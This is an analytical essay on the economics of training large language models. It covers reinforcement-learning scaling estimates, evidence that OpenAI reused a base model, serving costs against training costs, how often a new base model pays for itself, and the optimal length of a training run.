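In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate how much reinforcement learning it takes to raise a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Giving the o1 model 100 times as much computation at run time, so that it could reason for longer, raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain, so the full rise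 from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 is consistent with this estimate, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Earlier studies had estimated that 100 times as much pre-training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much computation at run time. By Ord's rule, matching that gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, which they could afford only because they started with so little. If reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before further gains became expensive.

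Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but treats the figure of 10,000 with caution. The estimate depends on a few points from charts that lack numbers on one axis. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri's recipe improved more than twice as fast as plain GRPO on comparable tests, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Since o1 and o3, much of the industry's effort has also gone into new kinds of task, which a mathematics score doesn't measure.

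Epoch AI claimed earlier that tripling post-training was worth at least as much as tripling pre-training. By Ord's figures, however, a tenfold increase in pre-training is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Part of the difference probably comes from how they attribute the gains. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, and Ord credits most of the resulting gain to the extra computation at run time, while Epoch AI seems to credit all of it to training. Epoch AI was also describing the first steps after a new method appeared, when gains came most easily.

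Ord's general point holds despite the criticism. Even the companies that report steady log-linear growth are describing equal gains from ever larger increases in compute. Those increases were worthwhile when reinforcement learning used 1% of the compute budget, but they are much less so when it uses half.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's 2025 releases show that a new method that uses little compute can greatly weaken the link between training compute and capability. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a very large pre-trained model. GPT-5, released in August, was better at many useful tasks, including coding, but Epoch AI concludes that its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Each earlier full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

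In a round-number example from Epoch AI, a model like GPT-4.5 might need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance with only $20 million of pre-training. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million, or by a factor of about nine. Epoch AI says the tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate that is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

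The factor also can't hold for every ability. According to the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, a balanced run with a tenth of the compute has about 50% more excess loss. Reinforcement learning can make up for the higher loss on problems with checkable answers, but it probably does much less for knowledge of obscure facts.

OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI suggests it didn't because reinforcement learning takes more compute per attempt on a very large model, and finding settings that work takes many experiments. OpenAI lacked both the time and the high-quality training tasks, and it was under pressure from rivals, especially in coding, where Anthropic's models were ahead. By this account, OpenAI chose the smaller base because it could improve it quickly, so the choice isn't evidence that a larger base would have gained less from the same training.

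Developing a model also takes compute for experiments as well as the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

Forecasters who judged the best model's capability by the size of the largest training run would have been wrong in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in that time used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute of the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, which amounts to more than 50-fold over the same period.

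### Which OpenAI models share a base

Kourabi and Patel make a stronger claim about the same period, that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains. This fits Epoch AI's account of heavy post-training on a smaller model, but Epoch AI does not name the base model. OpenAI doesn't publish the size, token counts or ancestry of these models, so the claim rests on outside reporting.

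Outsiders have tried to infer from models' behavior whether they share a base model. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, some of which hardly ever occur in its training text. The model never learns to handle these "glitch tokens" and may misread them or produce nonsense. Different companies use different token lists, but one company often keeps the same list for several generations, so a shared list is weak evidence of a shared base model. Shared glitch tokens are stronger evidence, because models with the same list but different training text tend to have different glitch tokens.

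A similar test compares when models' knowledge drops, using questions about events from each month. In informal tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 look related, while GPT-5.2 looks different. OpenAI's stated knowledge cutoff also moved from September 2024 for GPT-5.1 to August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Continued pre-training on recent text could move a cutoff without a new base, so the evidence on GPT-5.2 is mixed. Still, it makes the claim about the whole GPT-5 series less secure than the claim about o1, o3 and the first GPT-5.

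None of these tests can easily distinguish an old checkpoint from a fresh run on nearly the same text with the same design. This hardly matters for estimating how much reinforcement learning can add, because a fresh run with the same number of parameters and about the same pre-training should have about the same strengths and respond to it in about the same way. It matters more for counting compute, since a fresh run uses the pre-training compute again.

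### Documented reuse in open models

Developers of open models disclose more about reusing base models. DeepSeek built the base of V3.1 by continuing to train the V3 base, which had processed 14.8 trillion tokens. It added 839 billion tokens, about 6% more, with a focus on long documents. Moonshot AI extended training much further for Kimi K2.5. It trained the predecessor, K2, on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text and images, on top of the original 15.5 trillion.

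The loss formula gives a rough estimate of what the extra tokens alone would have added. Both models are mixtures of experts, with 37 billion active parameters in DeepSeek's and 32 billion in Moonshot's. If only the active parameters count, the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply that the extra tokens removed about 0.5% of the excess loss for DeepSeek and about 5% for Moonshot. These gains are small, but the developers were mainly adding skills the old base lacked, such as handling long documents or images. In Parmar's smaller-scale experiments at NVIDIA, most of the improvement likewise came from better-chosen text.

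The two cases also show that a finished base model can be given anything from a small amount of further training to a second run as long as the first. Whether a forecaster calls the result a new model is partly a matter of definition. Kimi K2.5, for example, started from K2's parameters, but half of its pre-training tokens were new.

### How fast OpenAI improved on one base

If o1, o3 and GPT-5 did share GPT-4o's base model, OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a rough measure of how fast a developer can improve without training a new one. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 128.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, a gain of 21.2 points in about 15 months, or roughly 17 points a year. The best scores from any company have risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

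On this measure, OpenAI kept up with the frontier while using an old base model, and may have improved slightly faster. But the comparison is not fully independent, because some of the best scores in the frontier trend came from OpenAI's own reasoning models. The calculation also uses only a starting and a finishing score, so it can't show whether progress slowed in between.

The gain also reflects both training and run-time computation. GPT-4o usually answered at once, while GPT-5 could reason at length first. Ord examined a similar step, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 to the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, and found that most of the gain came with chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. Reinforcement learning made those long chains useful, so part of that gain is due to training. But a developer can switch from short answers to long reasoning only once on each base model. Later gains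 have to come from better reasoning, still longer reasoning or a better base model.

The 17 points a year are therefore good evidence that reuse can sustain fast progress for more than a year after a new method appears, but weak evidence about a second period of the same length. A developer starting now would not have the advantage of starting with only 1% of its compute going to reinforcement learning.

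### Larger pre-training runs return

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that the low-compute period would end within about a year. It reasoned that once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the compute budget, scaling it further would take nearly as much compute as scaling the whole run. It said GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but acknowledged that shortages of text or practice problems could hinder this growth.

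By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel were reporting that OpenAI had fixed earlier problems with pre-training. They also saw the GPT-4o period as partly specific to OpenAI, because Anthropic, xAI and above all Google had made significant gains from larger pre-training over the same months. *GPT 6*, a page on the tracking site LifeArchitect, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking in April 2026 about a model known internally as Spud, which became GPT-5.5: "I think of Spud as a new base, as a new pre-train." Though the wording is loose, it confirms fairly directly that GPT-5.5 had a new base. It also suggests that OpenAI saw the model as a break with what came before, but it doesn't show which earlier models shared a base.

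GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas. If that is right, the run used more compute than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI had expected. Calculating the amount of compute would also require the length of the run.

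OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends). It doesn't break down the investment, so outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement came from a larger base model and how much from more reinforcement learning. The chess experiments give a reason to expect both to grow together, since a better base model gains more from reinforcement learning and a larger budget justifies more of it.

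From 2024 to 2026, developers seem to have trained a base model, improved it over several releases with reinforcement learning, and replaced it when further reinforcement learning became expensive. Prices loosely fit this pattern. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1, $14 for GPT-5.2, $15 for GPT-5.4 and $30 for GPT-5.5, and the last and largest increase coincided with the new base that Brockman described. Prices also depend on demand and on how much text a model can take in, so the smaller increases are weak evidence about model size.

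A forecast based on the assumption that OpenAI would keep the same base model would have done well from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and badly after that. Assuming instead that all additional compute would go to larger pre-training runs would have led forecasters to miss the progress from o1 to GPT-5.

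## Serving costs, research costs and how often a new base model pays

A developer keeps paying for a model after training, because every answer the model gives a user takes compute. The comparisons of longer training with larger models have so far left out this cost, which favours small models.

### What each served token costs

Running a finished model for users is called serving, or inference. It takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a model twice the size costs roughly twice as much to serve.

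Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the scaling law of Hoffmann's team. If a model trains on D tokens and later serves S tokens, counting both the text it reads and the text it writes, then

total compute = 6ND + 2NS

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" fixes the loss and searches for the model size and number of training tokens that reach it with the least total compute for training and serving. When the model will serve far fewer tokens than it is trained on, the best choice is the ordinary compute-optimal model. As the number of tokens served approaches the number of training tokens, the best choice shifts towards a smaller model trained on more tokens.

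| Compute-optimal model | Tokens served | Equally good model with the lowest total compute | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 276 billion training tokens | 200 billion | 5.4 billion parameters, 367 billion tokens | 2.6% |
| 13 billion, 577 billion | 1 trillion | 8.3 billion, 967 billion | 8.5% |
| 30 billion, 1.56 trillion | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion, 3.27 trillion | 16% |
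| 70 billion, 4.26 trillion | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion, 7.92 trillion | 12% |

These figures rest on Hoffmann's constants, which imply too many training tokens (about 61 per parameter in the last row) and so understate serving's share of the total. For the 30-billion-parameter model and ten trillion served tokens, Sardana's team found that a 13.6-billion-parameter model would save 28%. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives a model of about 11.6 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, and a saving of about 43%.

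The saving in money can be larger than the saving in compute. A chip that writes an answer one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that it does arithmetic at 1% of its peak speed, compared with 50% in training, and that each request has 70 tokens of input and 215 of output. Under these assumptions, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that serves two trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more compute than the best model of equal quality but costs 36% more. They estimated that developers should train a smaller model for longer if it will serve at least about a billion requests over its lifetime. Companies that process many users' requests together probably do better than 1%, which would raise that threshold. Developers also have to predict demand before training starts.

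Sardana's team trained 47 models, with 150 million to six billion parameters, to check whether such long training works. The ratio of tokens to parameters ranged from 10 to 10,000. Only the smallest model went beyond 1,000, and its loss was still falling at 10,000. The team took this as evidence against an earlier claim that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match a compute-optimal model. But the loss formula predicts the same steady fall, so the result doesn't settle whether there is such a limit.

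In these experiments, the formula overestimated what further tokens would add when it was fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. Even with all the data, no fit described the smallest model's longest runs well. Gadre's accurate predictions for overtrained models went no higher than 640 tokens per parameter, so the two studies can both be right. Calculations that involve thousands of tokens per parameter probably overestimate the benefit of long training.

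### Several attempts at each question

Small models become more attractive when users want many attempts at the same question. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A developer with a fixed serving budget can run more attempts with a smaller model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines this tradeoff with the scaling law and tests the result on 106 checkpoints, each with at most 901 million parameters. At one budget, a model with 37 million parameters gets about 27 attempts, while the largest model gets one.

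With equal training compute and equal serving compute, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, scored 49.9%, while the compute-optimal one, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although the best models were then somewhat less overtrained, as expected if overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

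This measure counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it suits problems where the user can recognise a correct answer, such as code that has to pass a test. It is of little use for advice or essays. The models were also so weak that the winning score on three of the tasks was below 2%, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

### Continuing or starting again when people use the model

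Serving costs can reverse the choice between training an old model further and training a new one. Suppose a developer trains a compute-optimal model further, to ten times its original tokens. The extra training takes nine times the compute of the original run. Training an equally good compute-optimal model from scratch takes about 6.2 times the original compute on Besiroglu's fit, but that model has about 2.5 times the parameters, so it costs more to serve.

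Let S be the number of served tokens as a multiple of the original training tokens. Serving a token takes a third of the compute of training on one, so the totals, in units of the original run, are

continuing: 9 + S/3

starting again: 6.2 + 2.5 × S/3

The two are equal when S is about 5.5. The table gives the totals for several levels of demand, again calculated from the fit rather than taken from a published result.

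| Tokens served, as a multiple of the original training tokens | Continue the old model | Train a larger one from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| 5.5 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 15.7 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 42.3 | 91.1 |

For a model like Chinchilla, 5.5 times the original tokens is about 7.6 trillion, or 27 billion requests of the length Sardana's team assumed. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, the threshold is lower, at about four times the original tokens, because the new model's advantage in training compute is smaller.

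In money terms, continuing to train the old model is the better choice once serving it costs more than about a fifth as much as the further training, whatever the price of an operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, and about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released from the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025. Serving therefore cost about 3.6 times as much as those training runs, far above a fifth.

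However, this calculation compares the old model with only one alternative. A developer that expects heavy use could instead train a new model that is smaller than compute-optimal. If it chooses the cheapest size for the demand it expects, the old model is cheapest only when demand is between about 13 and 80 times the number of tokens in the original training run. Below that range, a somewhat larger new model is cheapest, and above it, a new model that is smaller than the old one and trained for even longer.

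Measured in money, the range is about half to about three times the cost of the further training. OpenAI's ratio of 3.6 is just above that range, but the comparison is crude because the ratio combines all the company's models for a year. High serving costs are a strong reason to use small models with long training, but a much weaker reason to keep an old model.

### Where the research compute goes

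Reusing an old model can save a large share of a company's budget only if training runs take up a large share of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. A final training run here means the run that produced a released model, including its post-training.

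| Company and period of spending | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, the generation of training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

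For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the estimated operations in each run to dollars using assumed chip speeds, utilisation and rental prices, so the error ranges are wide. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total. Without MiniMax's video models, final runs' share of its spending falls to about 12%, although that figure is too low because the company's research spending still includes them. Final runs would also make up a larger share if measured in operations instead of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

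A company that avoided every final run would thus have saved 10% to 23% of its research compute. For OpenAI in 2024, that is about $480 million, or 7% of its compute spending including serving. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that total, at about $400 million. This figure uses the geometric means of Epoch AI's ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 processors, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour. Keeping one old base model, such as GPT-4o, saves much less. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $60 million using Denain and Wu's conversion, though anything from $12 million to $280 million is possible. Repeating GPT-4o's training would have taken about 1% of OpenAI's research compute for the year.

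A new base model costs more than its final run, though. Developers first test the design and settings in smaller runs, and that spending is part of the other 90%. A developer that keeps its old base avoids some of these tests, but none of the three companies has disclosed how much of its experimental spending goes to preparing new base models. Reusing a base therefore saves at least the price of the final run, and possibly much more.

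*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took 27% of that, or $2.38 billion, down from 44% a year earlier. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from other research. If final runs took a tenth of the $5.93 billion, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $600 million, a quarter of what serving cost.

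### The case for a new base every few months

If final training runs are cheap compared with serving, a developer could afford to replace its base model often. Some industry observers argue for doing so every two to six months, because the cost of serving a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three to ten a year. At that rate, each new model would soon pay for itself through cheaper serving.

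OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, so GPT-5.1 was the newest model for only a month. Under the argument's assumptions, OpenAI was spending $6 billion a year on serving, and GPT-5 accounted for half of it, or $250 million a month. If GPT-5.1 were 40% cheaper to serve, one month of use would save $100 million. A new base model that cost less than that would pay for itself before GPT-5.2 replaced it.

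The serving bill in this example may be too low. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* puts OpenAI's serving costs at $3.77 billion in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, from Where's Your Ed At, the newsletter that obtained the documents, gives $5.02 billion for the first half of 2025, compared with $2.5 billion in earlier press reports. If the leak is accurate, OpenAI was spending about $1.2 billion a month by the third quarter, and a 40% saving on half of that would be worth about $240 million a month. The leaked figure for 2024 is also twice Epoch AI's estimate, so the serving bill remains uncertain.

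The 40% figure depends on how fast costs fall. If they fall by a factor of ten a year, they drop 44% in three months, but at a factor of three they drop only 24%, and the monthly saving in the example shrinks to about $60 million.

The loss formula gives a rough estimate of what it would cost to train a model that is 40% smaller and just as good. If the old model was compute-optimal, the new one needs about 1.9 times its training tokens and 12% more compute. For a model of GPT-4o's estimated cost, that would be less than $70 million. If the old model had already trained on ten times its compute-optimal number of tokens, the smaller one would need nearly six times the old model's tokens and 3.5 times its compute, or about $210 million. Each further reduction in size costs more, but at $100 million a month, even $210 million would take about two months to recover.

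The example's arithmetic therefore holds up reasonably well. Its weak point is the assumption that cheaper serving requires a new base model.

### Why developers wait longer

Critics of the argument point out that the falling costs refer to performance on benchmarks, and that much of the improvement on benchmarks comes from post-training. With better post-training, a small base model that the developer already has can do work that used to need a larger one, which makes serving cheaper without new pre-training.

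Better software and hardware also cut the cost of serving an existing model. Willison (2026), who writes about AI tools, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the code that runs the model's calculations on its chips, and that this and related improvements cut serving costs by 20%. Servers that link more chips and memory have had a similar effect, though a company benefits from switching to them only once.

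Some recent price cuts are far larger than that. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* estimates that the cost of GPT-5.4-level capability fell 13-fold in four months, and its headline attributes the drop to GPT-5.6's work on its own serving. A 20% reduction in serving cost explains only a factor of 1.25. The rest probably came from smaller models that learned from larger ones, and perhaps from lower profit margins, since the estimate is based on prices. So new models do contribute to rapid cost declines, but they don't have to be new frontier base models.

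A new base model can also make the product worse at first, because the developer has to redo much of the post-training. The company chose the old base over other candidates after many experiments, so a first attempt at a successor may not beat a nine-month-old model, even with better methods. Beating an 18-month-old model should be much easier. Finding and fixing the new model's problems takes the time of a small number of skilled researchers, who may be scarcer than processors and could be improving the current model instead.

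These objections can be added to the cost calculation. Let F be the full cost of a new base model, including experiments and staff, and B the monthly bill for serving an up-to-date one. Suppose that demand grows just fast enough to keep B constant as serving gets more efficient. If new base models would cut serving costs at a continuous rate g per month, a model that is t months old costs e^(gt) times as much to serve as an up-to-date one. A developer that replaces its base every T months then pays an average extra cost per month of

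[F + B × ((e^(gT) − 1)/g − T)] / T

The table gives the interval T, in months, that minimizes this extra cost when B is $250 million, as in the GPT-5.1 example. Each column uses a different rate at which new base models cut serving costs. The rate in the last column, 1.4 times a year, applies if the total improvement is threefold a year and post-training, software and hardware deliver two-thirds of it (on a logarithmic scale) on the old base model.

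| Full cost of a new base model | Costs fall 10 times a year | Costs fall 3 times a year | Costs fall 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| $500 million | 3.6 | 5.6 | 10 |
| $1 billion | 4.7 | 7.4 | 14 |

The best interval between new base models is two to six months if they are cheap or deliver most of the savings. If a new base costs $500 million or more, including preparation, and only a third of the improvement depends on it, the best interval is around a year. This calculation covers only the cost of serving a fixed level of ability. A developer may also want a new base because it can do things the old one can't, which would shorten the interval.

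OpenAI's behavior fits the longer interval better. If Kourabi and Patel are right about GPT-4o's base, OpenAI kept it for well over a year, and GPT-5.1, the model in the example, did not have a new base. Yet OpenAI had a larger serving bill than almost any other developer, which gave it a strong reason to build one.

A larger serving bill would normally make it worth replacing the base model more often. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its serving bill tripled and a new base model cost the same as before, the best interval between base models would shrink by a factor of about 1.7. If the cost of a new base model also tripled, the interval would not change, because it depends only on the ratio of F to B.

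## How long a single training run should last

The estimate of how often a new base model is worth training assumed that each one has a fixed price. Training one also takes months, during which chips get cheaper, budgets grow and training methods improve. A developer that starts a run now gives up the better run it could start later.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this trade-off to derive a limit on how long a run should last. Epoch AI published the analysis and has updated it since.

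### Why the best length is 1/g

Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a set date, buys all its chips on the first day and keeps them until the end. If it starts earlier, the chips have longer to work. If it starts later, each dollar buys faster chips. Let compute per dollar grow at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts L years before the deadline then gets an amount of compute proportional to

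L × e^(−gL)

Making the run 1% longer gives the chips 1% more time to compute, but the developer has to buy them earlier and so gets gL% less computing power for its money. The gain and the loss are equal when gL = 1, so the best length is L = 1/g.

Sevilla's team estimated that compute per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which gives g = ln 2/2.46, or about 0.28, and a best length of 3.55 years. Anything else that improves while the developer waits adds its own growth rate to g. The compute in large training runs had been doubling every 6.3 months, a rate of 1.31. Subtracting 0.28 for better chips leaves 1.03 for bigger budgets. Image-recognition algorithms needed 44 times less compute after seven years of progress, a rate of 0.54, or about a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

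| What improves while the developer waits | Combined g | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms, as first published | 4.66 | 2.5 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms, corrected | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The original figure for the last case was a mistake. A reader of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong asked why the budget growth rate was 3.84 in that case and 1.03 elsewhere. A rate of 3.84 would mean that budgets grow 47-fold every year. Epoch AI corrected the result to 6.5 months in June 2023, but the summary and conclusion of its article still give the old figure.

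Another reader suggested naming the effect after the geneticist Craig Venter. In 1998 the Human Genome Project, which had started in 1990, expected to need five more years. Venter founded a company to do the job in two years with a newer method. The older project then switched to that method too, and both finished their first drafts at about the same time. The example supports the formula, since a project that started late with better tools caught up with one that started early. It also shows that a project already under way can avoid being overtaken by adopting the new tools.

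Developers rarely face a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has a similar effect. If many companies start runs at different times, the most compute-intensive model released in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. Under the formula, however, a run half as long as the best one still gets 82% of the compute, and a run a third as long gets about 65%. Other reasons to keep runs short, such as the risk of hardware failure or the wish to release a model soon, can therefore easily justify a shorter run than the formula recommends.

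The formula also assumes that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents a small share of the available capacity can do better by waiting until just before the deadline and then using very many chips for a short time.

### The limit with newer growth rates

Epoch AI repeated the calculation in 2025, using estimates that algorithmic progress was 3x a year instead of 1.7x and that compute per dollar grew 1.35x a year. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 1.10 and 0.30, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

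This version leaves out budget growth because developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, so they don't have to delay the start to benefit from next year's budget. Chip prices still matter, since money spent today can't buy next year's chips.

Leaving out budget growth probably makes the limit too long. Chips that join late in a run still have to use the training method chosen at the start, so the faster budgets grow, the more of the run's compute uses an outdated method. Epoch AI added budget growth to the original article in May 2026. With the 2022 rates, the limit is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months for chips and algorithms alone. The same equation gives about 6.6 months with the newer rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets.

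The limit on a run's length depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is also the least certain number. If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, the limit is 12 months when algorithms improve by a factor of two a year and 5.7 months when they improve by a factor of six. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three widely quoted estimates, all of a factor of three or four a year, agree only by coincidence because they measure different things.

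*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a different doubt, that growing compute budgets may explain most of the measured progress better than the passage of time does. The largest gains it reports grow with the scale of the run. If so, a developer that waits a year without a larger budget would gain less than the formula assumes, and its optimal run would be longer than the formula gives.

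Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year among 38 frontier language models released since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. In a separate breakdown of compute growth since 2018, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.53 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Longer runs therefore supplied about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about three a year instead of about 4.2. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

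The largest runs don't clearly follow the trend toward longer training. Epoch AI's table of run lengths includes six models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, and all six took between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times GPT-4's compute in slightly less time. Most of the lengthening came before GPT-4, since GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020. If growth of 1.4 times a year resumed from Grok 3's 90 days, runs would reach 8.6 months in the spring of 2028, about a year later than Epoch AI's central estimate. Six models are too few to show that the trend has ended, but there is no sign among them that the largest developers are close to the limit.

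### Moving an old run to new chips

The formula assumes that a run can't benefit from anything invented after it starts. Several readers of the 2022 post disagreed. Developers can load a checkpoint on newer chips and continue with a better training method, so the compute already used isn't lost. One reader expected developers in a race to reuse their models by enlarging them, for example by adding layers. Another thought that an existing run could benefit from new chips and software nearly as much as a fresh one, and that only large changes in architecture or training data would favour starting again.

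Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that a developer can copy an old model to a new cluster, but a model designed for the old chips will leave part of the new ones idle. Each generation of chips changes the balance between memory, arithmetic speed and the links between chips, which changes the best depth and width of the network and the best batch size.

New chips also gain much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number with fewer digits. Some models work at lower precision without changes. Others become unstable unless the developer changes the architecture by adding layers that keep the model's internal numbers small, and some may not work at all.

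Gwern's other concern was that an old model may have hidden faults. The researchers who built BigGAN, an image generator, restarted failing runs from thousands of steps earlier, but the runs still failed eventually. Gwern had seen the same thing when training such models. A developer might change the optimiser halfway through a language model's run and damage the model without noticing, so that no amount of further training could match a fresh run. Gwern also cited OpenAI's Rerun, which clearly beat the much-altered OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute, although that ratio overstates how much extra compute reuse requires.

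Gwern thought the case for continuing to train an old model would depend on what kind of progress came next. If chips stayed much the same and progress came from better data, a developer could keep upgrading one Chinchilla-like model indefinitely. A fresh run might save around a third of the compute through better settings, which would be too little to justify retraining. If chips moved to radically different arithmetic, such as that of networks whose parameters take only two values, the old models would be nearly useless as starting points.

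A developer that has to start again because of new chips will also adopt all the software improvements made since its last run. If either chips or software stagnates, developers have less reason to restart, so they keep the old model longer and then gain a great deal at once. Capability would then improve in larger, less regular steps, even if the average trend stayed the same.

### What an existing model can and can't take up

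The dispute is about which improvements a developer can apply to a partly trained model. As Gwern notes, a developer can move training to new chips, but the switch has drawbacks. People at EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, have said that OpenAI changed chips partway through GPT-4's training and that this lengthened the run. That account is second-hand, but it fits Gwern's view.

Better data is easy to adopt, and Parmar's experiments at NVIDIA showed that a well-chosen mixture of text helps a heavily trained model. But better data improves only the training still to come and can't undo what the model learned from worse text.

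The optimiser can also change partway through training. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with AdamW, Muon or random mixtures of the two. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser, and Muon is a newer one that has beaten it in large pre-training runs. The team then continued pre-training on the same kind of text, again with each of these options. With one fixed learning rate, models did better when the optimiser stayed the same. That advantage disappeared once the team tuned the learning rate for each combination, and using more Muon in either stage gave a lower loss.

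*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that a model pre-trained with Adam, the optimiser that AdamW is based on, did about 1% worse when fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam. That test also tried several learning rates, so poor tuning doesn't explain why the results disagree. But it used a small set of Wikipedia text, and the gap nearly vanished when the researchers trained only a small number of added parameters. What Zhao's team did is closer to continued pre-training on new text, so their result is the better guide here.

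A model switched late to the better optimiser still doesn't catch up with one trained with it from the start. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks after fine-tuning, from the same work by Zhao and colleagues.

| Optimiser in pre-training, then in fine-tuning | 24 billion pre-training tokens | 193 billion pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, then AdamW | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| AdamW, then Muon | 17.2 | 21.9 |
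| Muon, then Muon | 18.8 | 27.6 |

Switching to Muon at the fine-tuning stage gave the lightly trained model about half of Muon's advantage, and gave none to the model trained on eight times as much text. Fine-tuning is short compared with pre-training, so a long continued run would probably recover more of the advantage, but a heavily trained model again seems harder to change.

Size and architecture are much harder to change. Developers can enlarge a trained model, but the savings are modest. The old parameters usually don't fit a new architecture. Replacing the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is also disruptive because the model has learned a separate set of numbers for each token on the old list.

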